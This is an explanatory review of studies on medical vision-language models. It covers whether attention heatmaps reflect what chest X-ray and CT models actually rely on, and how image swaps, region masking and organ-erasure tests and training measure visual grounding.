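Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran a much larger test on generative vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They tested three versions of MedGemma: the released model and two they had fine-tuned, one in five layers and the other in all 34, to answer consistently when a question is reworded. They also tested LLaVA-Rad (built for radiology), CheXagent (built for chest X-rays) and Qwen3-VL (general-purpose). The controls were two classifiers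 trained on chest X-ray labels, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with heatmaps made by Grad-CAM.

For MedGemma, the basic heatmap showed the attention from the last text token to each of 256 image patches, averaged over layers 10 to 20. On 637 PadChest questions with radiologists' boxes, the released model's attention coverage was lower for those boxes (0.037) than for the same boxes shifted to one side (0.042) or for two kinds of random box (0.048 and 0.052). On 643 CheXlocalize cases, which have exact outlines, no heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its heat inside the outline.

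These localisation scores can't show what the models used. To measure that, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each of the 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded the fall in the model's margin, or how strongly it favoured its answer. They call the resulting map causal importance. For Qwen3-VL, they used an 8-by-8 grid to save memory. They compared attention with causal importance using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

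| Model on PadChest | Rank correlation | Causal importance inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, released version | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

All the confidence intervals for the correlations exclude zero. The MedGemma version with the most consistent answers had the most negative correlation, so the consistency of a model's answers does not indicate whether its heatmaps are faithful.

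### A negative correlation in nine patches

An invented X-ray with nine patches illustrates what a value near −0.1 means. The patient has an effusion at the bottom right of the picture, and the model correctly predicts an effusion.

| Patch | Attention (rank) | Fall in margin when hidden (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, corner | 0.30 (1) | 0.04 (6) | 25 |
| Centre, heart | 0.18 (2) | 0.12 (3) | 1 |
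| Top middle, neck | 0.14 (3) | 0.05 (5) | 4 |
| Top right, corner | 0.10 (4) | 0.01 (8) | 16 |
| Middle left, lung | 0.08 (5) | 0.08 (4) | 1 |
| Middle right, lung | 0.07 (6) | −0.02 (9) | 9 |
| Bottom right, fluid | 0.06 (7) | 0.90 (1) | 36 |
| Bottom middle, edge of fluid | 0.04 (8) | 0.30 (2) | 36 |
| Bottom left, lung | 0.03 (9) | 0.03 (7) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 132. For *n* patches, the correlation is

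ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 792/720 = −0.10

The two patches that show the fluid contribute more than half of the 132, because hiding them has the largest effect but they get little attention. Someone who looked only at the heatmap would think the model relied on a corner of the picture.

The correlation depends only on the order of the patches. If every fall in the margin were 1,000 times smaller, the correlation would still be −0.10, even though hiding any patch would make almost no difference. LLaVA-Rad's positive correlation has the same weakness. The model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its attention weakly matches the order of the patches' effects, but those effects almost never change the answer.

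The measure can also give a low score to a heatmap that highlights the right evidence. Suppose attention ranked the two fluid patches first and second, as the occlusion map does, but put the other seven in reverse order. The squared differences would add up to 112, and the correlation would be only +0.07. In a grid of 256, most patches probably have small effects whose order is largely noise, and together they can influence the correlation more than the few patches that matter.

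### How much of the result holds up

The vision-language models' heatmaps differ less from the classifiers' heatmaps than Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest when they conclude that the former fail where the latter pass. DenseNet had 20.9% of its heat inside the CheXlocalize outlines, and the best MedGemma heatmap had 21.4%. DenseNet's hit rate was 37.5%, while the best vision-language heatmap reached 51%.

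The classifiers pass because their heatmaps beat shuffled controls on every measure. But MedGemma's strongest heatmap also beat the controls on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings, and the other two findings had only nine cases combined. Having 21% of the heat inside the outlines isn't obviously low either, since outlines usually cover a small part of the image. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers and did no better than its shuffled control, had about 7% of its heat inside the outlines.

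The insertion test does not separate the groups well either. Restoring the hottest patches in DenseNet's heatmap first gave an area of 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but small, and the differences for the vision-language models were no larger in either direction.

A more serious problem is that Sadanandan and Behzadan give no causal correlations for the classifiers. Without a heatmap that does well on this test, it is hard to tell whether −0.1 reflects bad heatmaps or a test that almost any heatmap would fail. The results for RISE add to this doubt. RISE estimates importance by hiding many random combinations of patches, so its maps should roughly agree with those made by hiding patches one at a time, but the correlation was 0.01. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely responded to random masking, which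 left RISE's maps almost uniform.

Grey squares are also unnatural in an X-ray. Over a dark lung, one might resemble fluid, so the model would be responding to what the researchers added as well as what they hid. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much such choices matter for a breast MRI classifier. When they replaced patches with black, six heatmap methods had deletion areas between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order scored 0.355. They then removed patches from the transformer's attention calculation instead, so that nothing unnatural took their place. The random order now scored 0.512 and the two best methods 0.336, a difference that the black patches had almost entirely hidden.

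*Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) describes another way round the problem, called remove and retrain. Researchers delete the highlighted regions from the training images as well, then retrain the model so that it adapts to the gaps. If accuracy falls sharply, the regions contained useful information. However, this tests a new model, and the original may have used that information differently or not at all.

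Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and found no positive correlation with any of them, so the grey fill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still have weakened the effects in their insertion test.

Hiding one patch at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If a patient has fluid at the base of both lungs, the model may still report an effusion when either side is hidden, so both sides get low scores even though the model uses both. *AnswerMap* (2026) distinguishes regions that are necessary given the rest of the image, which occlusion measures, from regions that are sufficient on their own. Its method shows the model one strip of the image at a time.

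*AnswerMap* also reports a deletion test that compares attention with occlusion, although on everyday photographs. Qwen3-VL answered questions about text in the pictures, then answered them again after the researchers greyed out an eighth of each picture. Greying out the area with the most attention changed 19% of the correct answers, compared with 49% for an area chosen using an occlusion map and 8% for a random area. On a second set of questions, the figures were 3% for attention, 18% for occlusion and 4.5% for a random area, so attention was no better than chance. The test favours occlusion because both work by hiding parts of the picture, but the result still shows that a heatmap can do well on such a test and that attention does much worse.

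The negative sign of Sadanandan and Behzadan's correlations is less certain. When they ignored whether hiding a patch strengthened or weakened the answer, the correlations for attention became more negative, between −0.20 and −0.26. This counts against one possible explanation, which is that attention doesn't distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it, so hiding a high-attention patch may strengthen the answer. Three other methods also gave negative values, but on 300 VinDr-CXR questions, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06.

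The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that attention is a poor guide to what these models depend on. Among the models that used the image, no heatmap had a correlation above about 0.06 on either dataset. The evidence doesn't establish that attention generally avoids the important patches, or that classifiers' heatmaps are faithful.

### A bad heatmap or the wrong evidence?

Wang and colleagues point out that when a heatmap misses the disease, either the model or the method that drew the heatmap may be at fault. In the nine-patch example, the heatmap was at fault because the model used the fluid even though its attention was highest in a corner. This can happen in real transformers because they mix information between patches, and attention can also collect on patches that are not needed for the answer. McInerney and colleagues noticed that maps that missed the right region often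 highlighted edges and corners, perhaps because those look much the same in every X-ray.

Researchers sometimes treat attention maps as evidence of what drives a model's answer. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of eight medical vision-language models with marked regions in about 14,000 images. The match was worse than on everyday photographs, and the paper concluded that the models often fail to base their answers on the relevant regions. Attention maps alone can't establish this, because they don't necessarily show which regions influenced the answer.

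Liu and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence because it intervenes on the model. They blocked the question text's access to image patches that got little attention from the model's 20 best-aligned attention heads. Without retraining, average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 65.3% to 68.4%, so some of the information the model had been using was apparently unhelpful. But the improvement does not show that the original answers rested mainly on the wrong regions. Showing that the choice of patches mattered would require a control that blocks the same number of random patches.

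Sadanandan and Behzadan's own table suggests that MedGemma's heatmaps understate how much the model depended on the regions radiologists marked. The radiologists' boxes contained 15% to 18% of the causal importance but only about 9% of the attention. Qwen3-VL had the opposite pattern, with 20% of its attention inside the boxes but only 3% of the causal importance. This is more worrying because its heatmaps would have reassured a doctor without good reason.

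Researchers can also test which regions a model relies on without using a heatmap. CheXagent does not give access to the attention between its text and image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area inside the radiologist's box and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed area lowered the margin by 0.57 more than hiding a random region when they used grey, and by 0.69 more when they used blur. On PadChest the difference was 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. They suggest that CheXagent is suited to the way VinDr-CXR's radiologists drew their boxes. The two datasets also come from different countries, so other differences could be responsible.

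In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of failure by first finding cases in which the answer depended on the marked region. They asked six models whether a finding was present and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. They then used an image generator to redraw the marked region without the finding, and kept only cases in which the answer changed. They also redrew everything outside the region and discarded cases in which that changed the answer. This left 1,880 cases for direct answers. A heatmap that misses the marked region in one of these cases has missed something the model needed for its answer.

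The 11 existing methods tested often missed the marked regions. The overlap (IoU) between highlighted and marked regions averaged 14% for attention and 20% for occlusion. Choosing the best threshold for each method and model raised both to about 25%. One gradient-based method reached 39% on one of the three datasets, but only by highlighting nearly the whole image.

Xiong and colleagues did better with MedFocus, which hides whole anatomical regions, such as a lung or the heart, and chooses the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. Its overlap averaged 38%. Part of the reason may be that hiding a larger area removes more of any duplicated evidence. But MedFocus also chooses from the same anatomical regions that one dataset, ImaGenome, uses for its boxes. Its overlap was 54% on ImaGenome and 15% on VinDr-CXR.

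They also checked that MedFocus was not simply measuring damage to the image. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 when the region MedFocus chose was blacked out, and 0.57 when a region of the same size elsewhere was blacked out.

MedGemma answered 58% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only about a third of those correct answers passed both editing tests. On PadChest-GR, about one in eight correct answers passed both. Xiong and colleagues discarded the rest. MedGemma may have used the wrong evidence for some of them, but failing a test does not prove it. Valid evidence can lie outside the box, as the width of the chest does for an enlarged heart, and the generator may not remove every sign of a finding.

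Every question in the benchmark was about a finding that was present, so the correct answer was always yes. Gemma3-4B, a general-purpose model, answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all the checks. A model that says yes to almost everything could get a similar result without using the image.

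## Does the answer depend on the image, and on the right part of it?

If a model scores well by usually answering yes, neither its accuracy nor its heatmaps will show this. A more direct test is to keep the question the same, change the image and check whether the answer changes.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Of these, 452 came from MS-CXR, where the finding is always present and a radiologist has drawn a box around it. Another 1,400 came from MIMIC-CXR, with the finding present in 650 and absent in 750. The remaining 696 were about whether a sentence from a report, often with an error inserted, described the image accurately.

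All eight systems had open weights. Five received both the image and the question: the general-purpose models Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B, and the medical models MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B. Two language models, MedGemma-27B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, received only the question. The eighth received only the image. It consisted of linear classifiers, one per finding, on the frozen outputs of RAD-DINO, the encoder trained on X-rays without text.

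Each X-ray came in up to nine versions: the original, two swaps with other patients' X-rays, three versions with a black rectangle, and three with the X-ray removed, replaced by random noise, or replaced by a photograph of a cat.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

One swap uses a patient with the same label for the finding. If the question is "Is pneumothorax present?" and the original patient has one, so does the replacement, and a correct answer should stay the same. The other swap uses a patient with the opposite label, so a correct answer should change. Lotfinia and colleagues took the answers that were correct on the original X-ray and calculated

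(share changed by the opposite-label swap) − (share changed by the same-label swap)

Gemma-4-26B changed 22.3% of its correct answers under the same-label swap and 53.6% under the opposite-label swap, a difference of about 31 percentage points. The difference would be 100 points for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always says yes. It would also be 0 for a model that guessed yes or no with equal probability, because that model would change half its answers under either swap.

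| System | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, image only | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 72.2% (findings only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 46.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.9% |
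| MedGemma-27B, text only | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% |

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems into three groups. The first four in the table use the image. Mistral-Small-4 is unstable, because its answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. LLaVA-Med does not use the image, and all the answers it gave were yes. The two text-only models are in the same group as LLaVA-Med because they receive no image.

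The systems split into the same groups on 1,380 questions about Stanford's CheXpert images. The four that use the image had differences of 26.3 to 51.5 points, and Mistral-Small-4 had a difference of 0.8 points.

Gemma-4 kept 46% of its correct answers when the image was replaced with one that had the opposite label. On a yes-or-no question, each of those unchanged answers is a wrong answer about the new patient. Gemma-4 was right about 77.7% of the same-label replacements and 53.6% of the opposite-label ones, an average of 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The swap measure cannot distinguish a model that ignores many images from one that uses every image and misreads many of them. RAD-DINO had only the image to go on and still kept 40% of its correct answers.

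A clearly positive difference shows that the answers depend on something in the image that is correlated with the label. This may not be the disease, because the replacement patients can also differ in their tubes, other illnesses and type of X-ray. Suppose again that 80% of patients with a pneumothorax have a chest tube, as do 10% of other patients. A model that detects only tubes would be right about 80% of the replacements with a pneumothorax and 90% of those without one. Its difference would be 80 + 90 − 100 = 70 points, far above any system in the table, although it could not recognise a collapsed lung.

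Lotfinia and colleagues ruled out one such cue, the view from which the image was taken. When the team used only replacement images with the same view as the original, the groups did not change. The team did not match patients on tubes or other findings.

The results also vary widely between findings, which the averages don't show. Under the opposite-label swap, the four systems that use the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, three of the four changed less than 6%.

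Image swaps are harder to interpret when the study doesn't control whether the correct answer changes. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with a similar one and tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each. Accuracy fell by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may have relied less on the medical images. The smaller drop could also arise because two similar chest X-rays often have the same correct answer, in which case even a model that relied on the image would give the same answer after the swap.

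### Scoring well without an image

MedGemma-27B answered 55.3% of the questions correctly without images, more than LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small-4 did with them. On the MS-CXR questions it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three multimodal models that use the image.

This is because it answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, and yes is always correct on MS-CXR. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where the finding is more often absent, it scored 46.4%, while a model that always answered no would have scored 53.6%. MedGemma-27B also responded to 251 of the questions about report sentences with a request for the image instead of an answer. Lotfinia and colleagues excluded these from its score, and counting them as errors lowers it from 55.3% to 49.8%.

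A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on questions where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on those where it is no. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the questions that require the image, Gemma-4 scored 63.4%, Qwen3-VL 61.0%, MedGemma-1.5 57.4% and the text-only MedGemma-27B 53.0%. Having the image helped, but not by much. On the report sentences alone, Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL did no better than the text-only model by this measure.

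RAD-DINO had the highest accuracy on questions about findings, at 72.2%. This does not show that its encoder is better, because its classifiers had trained on thousands of labelled examples of these findings, whereas the other models answered without such training. The classifiers had also trained on about four fifths of the replacement X-rays, which may have raised RAD-DINO's swap results. Still, a linear classifier extracted more information from the X-rays than models with billions of parameters did, so those models did not use all the information available.

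Removing the image is the simplest test of whether a model needs it, but the result depends on the model's default answer. When Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 received noise or the cat photograph, every answer they gave to a question about a finding was no. Gemma-4 often replied instead, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The models therefore kept only their correct no answers, between 25% and 41% of the total. With no image at all, Qwen3-VL said yes to 30% of the questions and kept 64% of its correct answers. That 64% is not evidence that it hadn't needed the image for those answers, since noise contains no more information about the patient than a missing image does.

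Training can raise accuracy while making a model less responsive to the image. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared answers to four sets of medical questions when the images were real, blank or shuffled. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes a test in which the model fine-tuned with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8%, and the lowest sensitivity to the image, 39.8%.

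### Hiding the evidence

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the models used the right part of the image by blacking out the radiologist's box in the MS-CXR images. As controls, they blacked out a rectangle of the same size, either in the corner farthest from the box or at a matching position in the chest, usually the mirror image of the box on the other side.

| Share of correct answers that changed | Marked region hidden | Matching region hidden | Corner hidden |
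|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

All four systems changed more answers when the marked region was missing than when either control region was. This is better evidence that the region matters than high overlap between a heatmap and a box, because it comes from the answers. For Qwen3-VL, though, the marked region mattered only slightly more than the matching control region.

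The controls are needed because the correct answer was always yes and these models tend to answer no when an image looks unnatural, so a black rectangle could change an answer without hiding any evidence. The matching region is the stricter control because it also covers part of the chest. It can be too strict for findings on both sides, such as pulmonary oedema, which usually affects both lungs. Hiding the matching region changed a third to more than half of the multimodal models' correct answers about oedema.

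Most correct answers stayed correct when the marked region was hidden. Some probably came from shortcuts or a tendency to answer yes, but there are other explanations. In 176 of the 452 cases, the same finding had another box that stayed visible. A diffuse finding can also extend beyond its box. A rectangle drawn tightly around an enlarged heart still shows how wide the heart is, which may be why hiding the heart changed only 3% of Qwen3-VL's correct answers and 1% of RAD-DINO's. That can't fully explain the result, because hiding the heart changed 48% of Gemma-4's correct answers.

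Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. If hiding a region lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 60%, the answer is still "yes". RAD-DINO may therefore have used the marked region despite its low rate. Its result does show that a model can depend completely on the image and still have a low rate.

A model's confidence did not identify the answers that depended on the marked region, so a doctor could not use high confidence as a sign that the model had relied on the finding. Gemma-4's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the region was hidden and 99.7% for those that did not. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. Part of this gap is expected, because an answer with confidence closer to 50% is easier to overturn.

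### The same X-rays, read by radiologists

Two radiologists answered the same questions about 200 X-rays, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The four systems that use the image detected findings about as often as the radiologists did, but had many more false alarms: each wrongly reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the patients without it. The radiologists had the advantage of seeing the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the models received them at 224 by 224.

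Lotfinia and colleagues also showed the radiologists the images with the marked region blacked out. One radiologist changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%. The three multimodal models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7% of theirs on the same X-rays, so by this measure their dependence on the marked region fell between that of the two radiologists.

Some of the radiologists' unchanged answers may reflect evidence outside the box. One of them judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes accurately covered the main location of the finding. On those 50, the two radiologists changed 62.2% and 24.4% of their correct answers. Other unchanged answers may have been guesses. The radiologists were instructed to use their best judgement if the box covered the region they needed, and boxes appeared only on X-rays with the finding, so seeing one was a clue that the answer was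 yes.

In a second set of 80 X-rays, every patient had the finding in question, so the correct answer was always yes. Lotfinia and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the models had got wrong. Three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. The text-only MedGemma-27B scored 83.8%, and LLaVA-Med, which always answers yes, scored 100%.

### Hidden findings in written reports

Yes-or-no questions name the finding, whereas a model that writes a report has to decide which findings to mention. Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, tested eight vision-language models on report writing by hiding boxes in images from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR. They looked for two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the report still mentions a finding after its box is hidden. In a contextual shortcut, the report stops mentioning a visible finding when a different one is hidden.

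Suppose an X-ray shows a pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and an effusion at the bottom of the right lung. The model is using a direct shortcut if it still reports the effusion when the bottom of the right lung is covered, and a contextual shortcut if covering the effusion makes it stop reporting the pneumothorax.

Ruffini and colleagues found that the amount of shortcut behaviour varied widely between models and between the two datasets. The models that wrote the best reports were not always the ones whose statements depended most on the marked regions, so report scores are a poor substitute for this test.

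Some contextual shortcuts are reasonable. A radiologist who sees an enlarged heart and effusions will be more inclined to interpret hazy lungs as oedema, and might reasonably be less sure if those signs were hidden. Direct shortcuts are ambiguous in the same way as Lotfinia and colleagues' unchanged answers, because part of the finding may lie outside the box drawn around it.

### The closed models

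Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed models, because their confidence analysis needed the probabilities behind each answer. The swaps need only the answers, so anyone with access to a closed model could run them on it.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested closed models in *MedVIGIL*, using a different method. They assembled 300 cases from existing collections of radiology images and gave 16 models multiple-choice questions about them. One of the five options was always a refusal, such as saying the image was insufficient. Radiologists drew a box around the evidence for each answer. In one version of the image, everything outside the box was greyed out, and the original answer remained correct. In another, the area inside it was greyed out, and the correct choice was to refuse.

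| | Original image | Only the box visible | Box hidden (correct answer is to refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 91.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 64.6% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 69.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 60.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 63.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.3% | 33.9% | 42.7% |

When the evidence was hidden, even the best of these models answered about half the time instead of refusing. The radiologist, who had not helped to build the test, did so in 13.5% of cases. When a question assumed something the image contradicted, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reject the false assumption 22.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 36.8%, compared with 5.8% for the radiologist.

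Jiang and colleagues measure visual grounding partly by subtracting the score with the box hidden (last column) from the score with only the box visible (the column before it). This is misleading because the correct response is to refuse when the box is hidden but to answer when only the box is visible. A model that didn't use the image and never refused would score zero with the box hidden, so any questions it happened to answer correctly with only the box visible would count as grounding. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the largest gap, 49.5 points, mainly because it rarely refused. The radiologist's gap is only 4.5 points. Jiang and colleagues recognise part of this problem and include the score with the box hidden in their overall measure of grounding.

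A model can depend on the image and still fail to refuse when it should, because recognising that one crucial region is missing is a separate skill. When Jiang and colleagues removed the image completely, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 9.1%. The model evidently depended heavily on having an image, although some of the fall may come from refusals.

The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning step by step first, so the results may understate what they can do. Their developers have released stronger models since the test in May 2026, and the percentages may not apply to those.

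*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B on brain MRI. The models had to decide whether a tumour was a glioblastoma, which starts in the brain, or a metastasis, which has spread from elsewhere. When the researchers removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it, the models should have answered "unsure". They kept their diagnoses instead, according to the summary in *ORGANIC-3D* (Liu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

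Some evidence may have remained, because a large tumour can push aside brain tissue in slices where the tumour itself is not visible. That would not explain why the models also changed their diagnoses when the order of the slices was reversed, which removes no information. On one type of MRI scan, Gemini-2.5-Pro changed its diagnosis for 21.1% of patients after the reversal, and GPT-5.4 did so for 14.4%.

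## Erasing organs from CT scans, and training models to respond

Erasing an organ from a CT scan is a more precise edit than covering part of an X-ray with a rectangle. Software can outline each organ in three dimensions, so researchers can erase a kidney and leave the rest of the abdomen unchanged. In ORGANIC-3D (November 2026), Liu and colleagues used such edits to test existing models and train new ones.

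### Changing the patient, the organ, the lesion or the sentence

An encoder's score for a finding such as a kidney mass is the scan's similarity to "There is a kidney mass" minus its similarity to "No kidney mass". A generative model's score is the probability that it answers yes.

One test compares matched pairs of patients whose labels differ only in one finding, such as effusion. The matched-pair AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with the finding scores higher. Suppose a model cannot recognise effusions but detects atelectasis perfectly and uses it to score them, and 80% of patients with an effusion have atelectasis, compared with 20% of the others. Its ordinary AUROC for effusion is 0.80, but its matched-pair AUROC is 0.50, because in every pair either both patients have atelectasis or neither does.

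Matching depends on the quality of the report labels, and two patients with the same labels can still differ in severity. Liu and colleagues found that the label file released with Merlin left 74% of the positive findings unlabelled, so they used language models to extract the test labels again.

The organ-erasure test fills the affected organ with noise around the density of fat or soft tissue and, separately, does the same to a control organ. The effect is the AUROC lost by erasing the affected organ minus the AUROC lost by erasing the control. For example, if the AUROC for kidney masses is 0.85 on intact scans, 0.60 with both kidneys erased and 0.82 with the stomach erased, the effect is 25 − 3 = 22 points. The test excludes ten findings defined by size or shape, such as an enlarged heart, presumably because the filled region keeps the organ's outline.

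Lesion replacement is a finer edit that replaces an outlined lesion with normal tissue from the same organ. As a control, the same edit is made to a healthy part of that organ. A case counts as a hit if replacing the lesion lowers the score of the sentence about it more than the control edit does. For example, a case is a hit if the score falls from 2.0 to 1.2 when the nodule is replaced, but only to 1.7 when the healthy patch is replaced. A model that responded equally to both edits would have a hit rate of about 50%.

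The left-right test keeps the scan the same and changes the side named in the sentence. If the fluid is on the left, "effusion in the left pleural space" should score higher than the same sentence with "right". A model that scores them 0.31 and 0.34 fails. The result is averaged over left and right sentences, so a model that always scores "left" higher gets 50%.

### Accurate encoders that confuse left and right

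Liu and colleagues tested eleven released encoders, one of them in two versions. The table shows CT-RATE results for five of these encoders. ItemizedCLIP trains on separate statements from each report. COLIPRI is the encoder trained on both CT-RATE and lung-screening scans that have no reports. fVLM uses organ outlines at test time, so it processes each organ separately.

| Encoder | AUROC | Matched-pair AUROC | Organ-erasure effect (points) | Left-right accuracy |
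|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP | 0.732 | 0.655 | 1.9 | 55.2% |
| Jolia | 0.753 | 0.728 | 9.4 | 61.4% |
| fVLM | 0.777 | 0.702 | 12.4 | 52.4% |
| COLIPRI | 0.822 | 0.778 | 10.5 | 51.0% |
| ItemizedCLIP | 0.827 | 0.762 | 11.8 | 65.7% |

No released encoder exceeded 66% on left-right sentences, and COLIPRI, which had the second-highest AUROC, scored barely above chance on them. More training can also raise accuracy while making a model depend less on the correct organ. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned COLIPRI, its AUROC on the Duke scans rose from 0.748 to 0.774, but the organ-erasure effect fell from 13.4 to 10.4 points.

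COLIPRI's original training may explain its trouble telling left from right. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* describes a loss that pairs a positive sentence, such as "Small left effusion", with its negation, "No small left effusion", and trains the model to choose the one that fits the scan. This helps the model learn to detect whether a finding is present, but both sentences name the same side, so the model can choose correctly without learning which side is which.

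General-purpose models have had similar trouble. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues, in *Your other Left!* (2025), found that GPT-4o and three other models could not reliably identify relative positions in CT images. The models seemed to rely more on general knowledge of anatomy than on the image. That can work for locating the liver, which is nearly always on the right, but not for a kidney tumour, which can be on either side.

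Giving a model organ outlines at test time can make it depend on the correct organ. RADAR+ processes each organ inside such an outline, and two versions of it had organ-erasure effects of 20 and 23 points on Merlin's abdominal scans. No other released encoder exceeded 6 points. But RADAR+ treats both kidneys as one organ, and in one example it detected a tumour in the right kidney while its occlusion map highlighted the left.

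### Comparing a sentence with the organ it names

ORGANIC-3D starts from COLIPRI's image encoder, which turns a scan into 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 patch vectors. It adds 144 learned queries that gather information from the patches through cross-attention. Each of 16 organ groups has eight queries, and the other 16 queries cover the whole scan. The left and right lungs are separate groups, as are the two kidneys.

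Each sentence is then scored against the vectors of the organs it names:

S = cos( g(Σₖ βₖTₖ), h(t) ) / τ

The Tₖ are the vectors for those organs, and each weight βₖ depends on how well the corresponding vector matches the sentence. A sentence about the left lung can therefore use different image vectors from one about the right lung. The sentence embedding is *t*, *g* and *h* are projection networks, and τ is the temperature.

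Other CT models, including TotalFM and OKA-CT, also organise training by organ. *ARC-CT* (Isik, Ozaydin and colleagues, 2026) uses organ outlines to constrain its queries during training but does not need them at test time. It reached an AUROC of 0.86 over 18 chest findings.

The left-kidney queries can draw on any patch in the scan, so routing alone does not make their vector describe the left kidney. Liu and colleagues therefore added an attention loss equal to −log of the share of a query's attention that falls inside its organ. A share of 10% gives a loss of 2.3, and a share of 50% gives a loss of 0.7. The method requires organ outlines only during training.

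### What the score should be when the organ is missing

The organ-erasure loss uses two edited copies of a training scan *V*. The finding's own organ is missing from Vᵗ, and a control organ is missing from Vᶜ:

L = ρ(ℓ(Vᵗ) − b) + ρ(ℓ(Vᶜ) − ℓ(V))

Here ℓ is the finding's score plus a learned offset, and *b* represents the finding's base rate, which starts at the finding's frequency in the training scans and can change during training. The function ρ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and linearly with large ones.

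The first term pulls the score towards the base rate when the relevant organ is missing. The second keeps the score unchanged when another organ is missing. Training treats ℓ(V) as fixed in the second term, so the model cannot lower this loss by changing its score for the intact scan.

Suppose 20% of patients have an effusion. If the scores are log-odds, *b* starts at ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. The model gives a patient with an effusion a score of 2.5 on the intact scan, a probability of 92%. If the score is still 1.8 with the lungs erased, the error is 1.8 − (−1.39) = 3.19, and the usual form of ρ gives a loss of 2.69. If the score is 2.3 with the liver erased, the second term adds only 0.02.

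The target is the base rate rather than "absent" because a scan with the lungs erased doesn't show that they were healthy. Without information about this patient's lungs, 20% is a sensible estimate. Training the model to answer "absent" would teach it that a block of uniform tissue is a sign of health. The base rate is only an approximation, since an enlarged heart makes an effusion more likely even when the lungs are erased. Using the same target for every patient discourages the model from using that clue.

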